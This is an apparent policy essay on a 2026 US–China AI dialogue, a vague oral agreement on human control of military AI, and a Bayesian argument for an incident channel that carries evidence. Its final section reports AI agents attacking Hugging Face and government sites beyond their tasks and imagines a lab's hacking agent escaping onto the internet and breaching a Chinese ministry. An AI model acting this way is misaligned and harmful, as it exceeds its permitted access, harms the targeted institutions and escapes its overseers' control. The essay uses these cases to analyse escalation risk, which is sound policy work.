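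Trump's administration uses "super intelligence", or "SI", to mean AI in general. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that the two presidents had agreed on the term, but Xinhua called the subject just AI, both before the summit and in November. The super intelligence dialogue therefore need not concern AI that surpasses humans, and China's participation doesn't show that its leaders expect such AI soon.

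On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described his hopes for the talks. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the countries expected to share ways of testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command. The next summit, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific meeting in Shenzhen, was to advance the dialogue.

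Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives Xinhua's version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Xinhua's sentence contains no military promise, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found none in any written statement after the talks. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

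The agreement, as Bessent described it, is also vague. Requiring human involvement in "any" military decision would cover a drone choosing a target or a program breaking into an enemy's network, but banning autonomy only in "major" actions would leave both countries free to automate smaller ones. On 30 September the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, as Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide and act faster than its enemies. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on AI's advice.

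So the exchange due by November took place only in a loose sense. The leaders discussed AI and reached an oral understanding about weapons, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue or a shared method of testing models. Trump, who had been reluctant to add guardrails in September, said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" and would work on "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

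Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent saw no conflict between this and the understanding on weapons. He may be right, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms agreements while competing with each other, but those agreements were written down. The two presidents were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

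### When an AI agent's break-in looks like an attack

An AI agent could break into a foreign government's computers without orders from any government, and the victim could mistake this for an attack by a state. An incident channel could help keep such a mistake from leading to war. Few people had considered this route to war before 2026. It is separate from the five steps from AGI to war, which all depend on what governments believe about a rival's AI.

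Suppose an American laboratory trains agents on hacking exercises, and one escapes onto the internet and breaks into a Chinese ministry's server to help finish its task. Chinese investigators see a skilled intrusion coming from an American data centre. They know that American intelligence agencies can carry out such intrusions and that American companies work with them. The laboratory may not yet have noticed anything, so if Chinese officials ask, American officials may honestly deny knowing about it. If the server belonged instead to a military command or a power grid, Chinese officials might think the break-in was preparation for a strike.

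None of the systems involved would have to be AGI. The agents at Hugging Face attacked targets unrelated to their task, and METR investigated but did not publish its findings until late August, weeks after the event. In 2026 OpenAI's agents also intruded on Australian and US government sites. Those governments are allies and could ask OpenAI, an American company, what had happened, but Chinese officials would find it much harder to get an answer or to believe it.

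Bessent came close to making this connection. On 10 November he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and referred to the direct channel for serious incidents. But his reported remarks do not mention runaway agents or the intrusions of 2026, and he could have meant many kinds of misunderstanding. Ten days later he told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models". That is wrong, since OpenAI's agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face. Officials would need to use the channel to correct mistaken attributions like this one.

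A call may not be enough to correct it. Suppose Chinese officials first think there is a 10% chance that the break-in was an accident and a 90% chance that Washington ordered it. An American official calls to say that it was a runaway agent. If Washington would make this call after 95% of accidents, but also after 30% of deliberate attacks as a cover story, the chance of an accident becomes

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 26%

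The call helps, but a deliberate attack still looks much more likely than an accident. Suppose Washington also sends the agent's records, and could fake convincing ones for only 2% of deliberate attacks. Replacing 0.3 with 0.02 raises the chance of an accident to about 84%. These numbers are invented, but they show why the channel needs to carry evidence as well as calls. The records might reveal how the laboratory trains its models, which it would not want China to see. Amodei's embedded evaluators could perhaps confirm an accident without handing over everything, if Beijing trusted them.

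The warning must also reach the right people in time. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket after notifying Russia, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar operators, who took the rocket for a possible American missile. Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated before the operators realised that the rocket was heading away from Russia. An AI company would have to discover what its agents had done and tell its government before anyone could use the channel, and the other side could take a long silence as a sign of guilt. Liao told VOA that nobody has yet worked out concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or worsen a war, and called for this work to be done before there are terrible consequences.
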